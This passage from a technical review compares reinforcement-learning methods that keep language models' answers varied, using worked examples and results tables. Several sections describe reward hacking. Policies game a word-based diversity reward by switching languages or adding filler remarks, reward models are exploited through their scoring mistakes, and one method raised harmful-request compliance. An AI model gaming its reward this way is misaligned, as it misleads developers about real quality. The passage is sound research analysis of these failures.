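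On the other task, MARA found 1,235 molecules above the stricter threshold, compared with 1,098 for the standard method, REINVENT. But with one of its settings changed, REINVENT found 1,488, more than MARA found at any of the three values tested. The results varied a lot between runs, so neither method has a clear advantage here.

The drop in distinct groups illustrates a limit of MARA, which aims for equal probability across good texts rather than across good ideas. If a thousand good texts express one idea and ten express another, the optimal policy gives the first idea 99% of the time. MARA can also favour long answers, because long texts usually have much lower reference probabilities. If the anchor's log-probability is −50 and a longer answer's is −250, the longer answer gets an extra 200β of reward, which is only 0.2 at β = 0.001 but 20 at β = 0.1.

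### Several plausible reward functions

When a user asks for a story without saying what kind, no single scoring rule is right. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose training on a range of plausible reward functions. They call the method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). It draws n answers from the policy, picks a reward function at random and counts only the best answer's reward:

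maximize E[max(R(y₁), ..., R(yₙ))],

where E averages over both the answers and the reward functions, R.

Suppose 60% of users want coffee, 30% want tea and 10% want water. Each group has a reward function that gives 1 to its drink and 0 to the others. Averaging these functions gives coffee a reward of 0.6, tea 0.3 and water 0.1, so without a KL penalty the best policy always suggests coffee. Under ROSA, a second coffee adds nothing for a user who wants coffee, while a tea could satisfy someone else. If a share α_i of users want drink i and the policy suggests it with probability p_i, the objective is

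Σ α_i · (1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ).

The paper derives the best policy for objectives of this kind. For the three drinks, it gives:

| Answers drawn, n | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

With n = 2, the policy never suggests water, so it can still leave out a small minority's choice completely. As n grows, the shares become more equal, regardless of how few people want each drink. If the only choices were coffee and tea, and 60% of users wanted coffee and 40% wanted tea, n = 2 would reproduce that split exactly.

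ROSA makes variety optimal by combining several reward functions with a score for the whole set of answers. With only one reward function, a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer remains optimal, however many answers it generates.

The training algorithm compares the n answers under each reward function. The best answer's advantage is its lead over the runner-up, and the others get zero. The algorithm then adds up each answer's advantages, weighted by the probability of each reward function. If the policy draws three coffees and a tea, the coffees tie under the coffee drinkers' function, so their advantage is zero. The tea leads by 1 under the tea drinkers' function, which becomes 0.3 after weighting, so training makes tea more likely.

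This could protect stories that divide readers. Suppose half of readers score story A 1 and story B 0, the other half do the opposite, and everyone scores a pleasant third story 0.7. Ordinary training would select the pleasant story, because A and B average only 0.5. With n = 2, ROSA's best policy produces A and B 30% of the time each and the pleasant story 40%.

ROSA might also handle near-ties without a threshold. If the gap between two stories' rewards is small compared with the uncertainty in the reward, some plausible reward functions will score one story higher and some the other, so both can remain possible outputs. If one story is clearly better, all the plausible functions will score it higher.

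### What the ROSA experiments tested

In the first language experiment, a very small model wrote sequences of integers under two opposite reward functions. One rewarded numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded the opposite parity. With ordinary training, the model learned nothing, because the two rewards always averaged to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus, which didn't help. The ROSA policies learned to produce both kinds of sequence.

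The next experiment trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions gave 1 for a correct answer within a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges, from under 400 characters to over 4,000, and was just as accurate overall.

Longer answers weren't necessarily more useful, though. The paper prints a 196-character solution and a 4,245-character solution to the same problem about complex numbers. The long one does the same calculation several times and keeps returning to general remarks about imaginary numbers. The policy had learned to fill the required length, which was all this reward function rewarded beyond a correct answer.

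The researchers also trained Gemma with eight judges per problem, of which six, three or one had the right answer. The policy wasn't told which judges were right. ROSA coped with the wrong judges better than ordinary training. It also beat two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores, which used either the lowest score or the average minus the standard deviation. On unseen competition problems, the ROSA policies did better on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This measure suits a policy that spreads its answers over what several judges accept, because one correct answer is enough, so a user who reads a single reply may benefit less.

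All these rewards came from fixed rules or from simulated judges with set answers, so the method's effect on open-ended writing is still unknown. To use it for stories, a developer would need a suitable collection of reward functions, which could come from groups of reward models trained to reflect how people's preferences divide. A panel of language-model judges would be easier to assemble, but judges make many of the same errors, and ROSA can't preserve an answer that every judge underrates.

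### Errors at the threshold

MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so the reward model doesn't have to get those differences right, but it still has to put good answers above the threshold and bad ones below it. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8, the anchor's reward is 0.9 and β is 0.01. Two stories that are as common as the anchor under the reference model score 0.801 and 0.799. Ordinary training would favour the first by 1.2 to 1. MARA raises the first story's reward to 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.799, so the odds become about 24,000 to 1.

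A biased reward model can also exclude whole kinds of answers. If it underrates unfamiliar writing, good but unusual stories may all fall below the threshold, where MARA won't raise their rewards. If it overrates bullet points, most of the answers that pass may contain them.

Choosing the threshold is also hard. In the creative experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch, so some answers always passed, even if every answer in the batch was poor. Reward model scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a single threshold for many prompts would let more answers through on prompts whose answers tend to score higher. The experiment drew only five answers per prompt, which is very few for setting a separate percentile threshold for each prompt.

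### Rare answers include rare mistakes

The KL penalty normally discourages answers that the reference model almost never gives. Some of these are original, but others are nonsense that happens to score highly. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA can be seen as relaxing the penalty for high-scoring answers, which removes the protection against a bad answer once its score passes the threshold.

Whether that makes things worse depends on β. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a meaningless answer 1 and correctly scores a good answer 0.9, and the reference model produces the good answer 10,000 times as often. With β = 0.1, the ordinary optimal policy would produce the meaningless answer only 0.03% as often as the good one, while MARA would make the two equally likely. With β = 0.001, the ordinary optimal policy would produce the meaningless answer almost every time, so making the two equally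 likely would be an improvement.

ROSA has a similar risk because an answer needs to score highest under just one reward function to get a share of the policy's replies. Suppose seven of eight equally weighted judges accept one good answer and nothing else, and the eighth accepts only a piece of nonsense. The optimal policy then gives the nonsense in an eighth of its replies at n = 2, and in 43% of them at n = 8. Using the judges' lowest score would prevent this, but it would also penalize any story that even one judge scores low.

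### Flatter rewards and slower learning

Bringing scores closer together also lowers reward variance, which can slow reinforcement learning even when the reward model ranks answers perfectly. So the shape of the curve matters as well as its ceiling. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* found that sigmoid curves centred on the reference model's score gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. Most answers score close to the reference at the start of training, and a centred curve is steepest there. A curve that started flat and then rose sharply gave lower win rates early in training, and reward hacking followed later.

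ROSA slows down in a different way, because two sampled answers that are equally good under a reward function get no advantage from it. Such ties become more common as the policy improves or n grows. With two equally likely reward functions, the objective is about 200 times flatter around its optimum at n = 16 than at n = 4. The paper suggests keeping n below twice the number of reward functions. It also offers a softer version that replaces the maximum with a weighted average, so answers other than the best still affect training.

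Rescaling rewards to speed up training could undo the benefit of reshaping them. If every sampled answer scores well above Wang and colleagues' baseline, the reshaped rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which stretches those small gaps back to full size. GX-Chen and colleagues avoided this in the creative experiment by building MARA into an algorithm like RLOO, which normally has no such division.

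## Can answers be rewarded for differing from one another?

ROSA scores a set of answers by its best member and produces variety only because it uses several reward functions. A more direct approach is to reward an answer for being unlike the other answers to the same prompt. This can keep a policy producing many kinds of good answers. But it usually requires a measure of difference, and the policy can learn to score well on that measure without offering users anything new.

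### Why scoring each answer separately isn't enough

Suppose a policy suggests coffee with probability p and tea otherwise. Its expected reward is

p · r(coffee) + (1 − p) · r(tea).

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy always suggests the higher-scoring drink. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if the scores tie, always suggesting coffee is still optimal. No pair of scores makes an even split better than every other split. Adding a KL penalty can favour a mixture, and MARA relies on this penalty to make good answers equally likely.

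Now suppose the developer draws two answers, averages their rewards and adds a bonus of 0.1 if the answers differ. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Without a KL penalty, the best policies are:

| Coffee's lead in reward | Best share of coffee, no bonus | Best share of coffee, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 75% |
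| 0.2 or more | 100% | 100% |

The bonus keeps near-tied answers almost equally common and still eliminates an answer that is clearly worse.

*Poly-EPO* (2026) describes this kind of training as set reinforcement learning, in which all the answers in a set share one reward. This makes it hard to credit the answers that raised the reward. If a policy answers "coffee" three times and "tea" once, each "coffee" gets as much credit for the set's variety as "tea" does.

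*SPIRAL* (2026) assigns credit more precisely. It samples more answers than one set holds, scores many sets drawn from them, and credits each answer with the average advantage of the sets that contain it. Suppose the answers are three coffees and one tea, the sets are pairs, and a pair scores 1 if its answers differ and 0 otherwise. Every pair containing the tea scores 1, so the tea averages 1. Each coffee averages 1/3, because it differs from only one of the other three answers.

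### Multiplying quality by distinctness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give each answer its own reward, which also depends on the other answers in the group:

reward of answer i = r(x,y_i) × (share of the other answers that differ from y_i).

A classifier trained on human annotations determines whether two answers mean the same thing. In the group of three coffees and a tea, the tea's distinctness is 1 and each coffee's is 1/3. As coffee becomes more common, its distinctness falls, so training should settle where both drinks earn the same reward. If coffee's quality score is 1 and tea's is 0.9, the rewards are equal when coffee's share of answers is 1/1.9, or about 53%, ignoring the KL penalty. An answer with a quality score of 0 gets no reward, however unusual it is.

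Multiplying quality by distinctness works as intended only if the quality scores are positive. Suppose two answers both score 2 for quality, but one has a distinctness of 1 and the other 1/3. Their rewards are 2 and 0.67. Subtracting 3 from every quality score would not change the Bradley-Terry loss, but the rewards would become −1 and −0.33, and training would favour the more repetitive answer.

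Li and colleagues used their method, Darling, to train two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model for quality. The table compares Darling with GRPO trained on quality alone. Language-model judges produced the win rates and creative-writing ratings.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating | Distinct kinds of answer |
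|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Darling also helped two Qwen3 base models on competition mathematics. Compared with GRPO, it raised the chance that a single answer was correct by 3.5 percentage points for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 14B model. It raised the chance that at least one of 128 answers was correct by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

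Part of Darling's gain in quality comes from a separate change, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues removed the division from ordinary GRPO, the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half the way to Darling's 55.2%. On a set of creative-writing prompts, removing the division accounted for nearly all the improvement.

In the same tests, removing the division raised the number of distinct kinds only from 2.08 to 2.28 without a diversity reward, but from 3.35 to 5.49 with one. This may be because, once the answers are all different, only small gaps in quality separate their rewards, and the division scales those gaps up to the size of large ones.

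Multiplying quality by distinctness seems less important. A version that put the two on the same scale and added them produced 5.23 distinct kinds of answer, with similar quality. Adding also avoids the problem with negative scores.

### Training on rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues build diversity into the preference pairs for DPO instead. In their method, DivPO, the model writes a pool of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The developer chooses a percentage, ρ, of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that distance of the highest score count as good, and those within that distance of the lowest count as bad. The most unusual good answer becomes the preferred answer, and the least unusual bad answer becomes the rejected one. At ρ = 0, this is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers.

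An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or a language-model judge picks it out.

The largest gains came from a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, the model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people and divided the number of unique values for each attribute by the number of valid outputs. The average over the three attributes was 24% before further training, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods drawing new pairs from the model during training. A separate reward model gave the three models' outputs about the same scores for quality.

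The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, but this figure comes from lists of five words that could appear in a story. The quality score for these lists was 6.4% lower. To produce full stories, the researchers had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph from each list. The stories based on DivPO's lists had 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was 2.3% lower.

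DivPO has done less well in tests on broader prompts. Li and colleagues, whose team included several of DivPO's inventors, found that DivPO reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer Llama 8B gave from 5.28 to 4.34, although GRPO reduced it much further. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) found that DivPO left the number unchanged in one model and reduced it by 6% and 4% in two others.

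Samuel and colleagues argue that post-training can remove whole kinds of answer from the pool, so that no selection rule can choose them. When they asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game, all ten replies described nearly the same translucent child spirit. Their method, ReDiPO, adds answers from the base model to the pool. The post-trained model rewrites these in its own style, and filters remove unsafe or poor ones. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar quality scores and marks as preferred the one that is less like its nearest neighbour in the pool.

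| Model | Base model | Post-trained model | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

Each number is how many distinct kinds of answer appeared among ten. When Samuel and colleagues formed random pairs from ReDiPO's filtered pool for OLMo, the number reached only 5.76, so the larger pool wasn't enough without the preference for unusual answers. Quality mostly held up, but Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%.

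"Similar quality" was a loose requirement, since two answers could differ by up to 6 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 6 means 99.8% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reward models often overestimate margins, so the real difference may be smaller, but some preferred answers were probably worse than the rejected ones.

### Rewarding the best of k answers

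Some methods need no measure of difference. *The Best of N Worlds* trains a policy to maximize the expected score of the best of k answers:

E[max(r(y₁), ..., r(y_k))].

Each answer's training reward comes from the sets of k answers that contain it. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and k = 2. An answer's reward is the sum of the higher scores in its three pairs, divided by six, the number of possible pairs. The rewards are 0.33, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.50, so training reinforces the top answer most and treats the two weakest alike.

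Like ROSA, the objective favours variety when the policy can't predict which approach will succeed. If one method solves 60% of a group of similar problems and another solves the remaining 40%, the best policy for k = 2 divides its answers 60:40 between them. The chance that at least one answer works is then 76%, compared with 60% if both answers use the first method. If the policy can predict which method a problem needs, the objective doesn't reward trying the other. It also doesn't reward writing different kinds of story if a single reward model consistently scores one kind higher.

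*The Best of N Worlds* tested the objective on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. The table gives average scores for a single answer and for the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests: single | CodeContests: best of 128 | LiveCodeBench: single | LiveCodeBench: best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward, one epoch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
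| Ordinary reward, four epochs | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Best of k, one epoch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

After one epoch of training, the best-of-k objective did slightly better than the ordinary reward with 128 answers and slightly worse with one. On LiveCodeBench, training longer with the ordinary reward gave the highest best-of-128 score. None of these scores measures how many kinds of solution the model uses.

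Once one answer in the set has a perfect score, further correct answers can't raise the maximum. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead has the model list K answers in a single reply and bases the reward on how many belong to a known set of correct answers. A separate format reward discourages duplicates. This suits questions with several known answers, but not tasks like story writing, where nobody can list all the good answers in advance.

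### How a policy can game a diversity reward

The easiest way for a model to make its answers seem different is to change the wording. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. In mathematics, the policy raised this score by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for Darling. On chat prompts, the word-based reward matched Darling on quality but produced 3.59 distinct kinds of answer, compared with Darling's 5.49.

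A classifier that compares meaning is harder to exploit, but one of Li and colleagues' examples shows a possible weakness. They asked for a single website to buy a leather wallet from, with no explanation. Before training with Darling, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards, it suggested three different brands in four replies and gave long reasons each time. Li and colleagues count the two replies that named the same brand as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differed, but a user who wanted only a name would see the same suggestion twice. If the classifier treats a new explanation as a new answer, training may encourage the policy to add explanations that nobody asked for.

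Rewarding the average distance between answers has a different flaw. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates that a policy can raise the average by alternating between two very different answers. The paper's method, DQO, instead uses the determinant of the matrix L of similarities between the answers' embeddings. The determinant measures the volume that the embeddings span, which shrinks when answers repeat one another. The objective adds α · log det(L) to the total reward, and a practical version uses L + I, where I is the identity matrix, to keep the logarithm from falling toward minus infinity.

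An extreme example with four answers shows the difference:

| Set of answers | Average cosine distance | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two copies each of two answers with opposite embeddings | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Four unrelated answers | 1 | 2.77 |

The average ranks the two repeated answers above the four unrelated ones, while the determinant scores the repeated answers zero for variety. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With ordinary rewards, the model kept recommending the same city. With average distance, it recommended mostly two cities, and with the determinant, it recommended the widest range.

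In practice, DQO credits each answer with how much the set's score would drop if that answer were removed. With three identical coffee answers and one unrelated tea answer, the tea answer gets 0.69 and each coffee answer gets 0.29.

A reward that counts specific features needs its own safeguards. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward stories for varying in genre, style, tone and the names they contain. The reward for names depends on the share of other stories that use each name, averaged over the names in the story. If every story named only the same hero, adding nine new names to one story would cut its average overlap from 100% to 10%, even though the hero hadn't changed. Their method, DivLM, therefore limits how many names can lower the average. With a limit of three, the overlap would fall only to 33%, and names after the third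 would earn nothing more.

### Odd answers that barely pass

A policy can also earn a diversity reward with strange answers that are just good enough. DivPO is vulnerable to this because it picks the most unusual answer in the good band, even if that answer barely qualifies. A single very low score can also make the band too wide. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, a good answer must score at least 7. Adding one answer with a score of −20 would stretch the range to 30 points and lower the minimum to 1. In the full-story test, raising ρ from 1% to 50% increased the number of unique words by 30% and lowered the quality score by 7%.

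*DIVE* deals with this risk by removing extreme outliers from the pool before it selects diverse answers. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, measures diversity only among valid rewrites, so failed rewrites aren't rewarded for being different. Removing outliers could also remove original answers, because an original story and a bad one can both be far from the other answers.

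DivLM adds the diversity reward only if a story reaches a quality threshold. A story below the threshold still receives its quality score, so training can still improve its quality. The quality score combines three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, whether it is complete, and whether it avoids comments about itself. Very short or incoherent stories get a penalty. A dull story and a brilliant one can both pass every check, in which case their rewards differ only in the diversity reward.

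Darling's reward rises with an answer's quality as well as its distinctness, so an answer that barely passes gets a lower reward than an excellent one that is equally distinct. This helps only if the reward model scores the excellent answer higher.

Training for diversity can make a model much worse at conversation and less safe, as Samuel and colleagues found when they compared ReDiPO with DDPO, which gives more weight to DPO pairs whose preferred answer is unusual. After training on the same story prompts, Qwen3-4B produced 6.83 distinct kinds of answer with DDPO and 5.88 with ReDiPO. But with DDPO it scored 5.3 out of 10 for general conversation, compared with 7.4 with ReDiPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%. These differences may come partly from the data, because DDPO trained on human-written stories.

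### What the methods require

The methods differ in how they detect variety and how much they rely on the quality score.

| Method | Measure of difference | Answers per prompt | Use of the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling | classifier of meaning | 8 | multiplies distinctness |
| DivPO | probability, word frequency or a judge | 100 in the word-list test | sorts answers into good and bad |
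| ReDiPO | embeddings | 32 | filters and matches answers |
| *The Best of N Worlds* | none | 8 | determines the whole reward |

Comparing every pair of answers takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 496 for a group of 32. Darling makes these comparisons throughout training, while ReDiPO makes them once, before training. DivPO avoids pairwise comparisons when it uses the model's own probabilities, but a rare wording of a common idea can then count as unusual.

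Training for the best of k gives the most credit to the highest-scoring answer, so the accuracy of the top score matters most. Unit tests are reasonably accurate for this purpose, but a learned reward model may give the highest score in a group to an answer that exploits one of the model's mistakes.

### Stories that still share a shape

A measure of difference protects only the kinds of variety that it detects. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined two features of stories that ordinary measures can miss: the type of opening and the emotional arc, or how the mood changes over the story. Both became more uniform even with post-training designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary diagnosis was that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data.

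For example, eight stories could have different heroes, settings and vocabularies but all open with a description of the weather and move from grief to hope. Counting distinct words wouldn't reveal this pattern, and embeddings of whole stories might reflect the settings more than the shared structure.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes diversity-aware methods for using repeated words or embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. DivLM does specify some properties, but not openings or emotional arcs. Developers could add these to the reward if a judge could label them reliably. For genre, style and tone, DivLM's judge agreed with people about 90% of the time, close to the 92% agreement between people. The reward would still miss any property that nobody had thought to measure.

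### What readers notice

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also asked people about the results. Three raters judged sets of five stories for 30 prompts, giving these average ratings:

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Readers found DivLM's sets clearly more varied than DQO's and about equally good. DDPO's sets seemed hardly more varied than DQO's and much lower in quality, which fits DDPO's low scores in Samuel and colleagues' tests. DivLM's advantage over DQO suggests that rewarding features readers can name may work better than rewarding distance between embeddings. But DivLM also trains the model on 18 million tokens of fiction before reinforcement learning starts, which may explain part of the advantage. The readers also scored the sets instead of choosing between them, so the ratings don't show how much quality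 a reader would give up for a more varied set.
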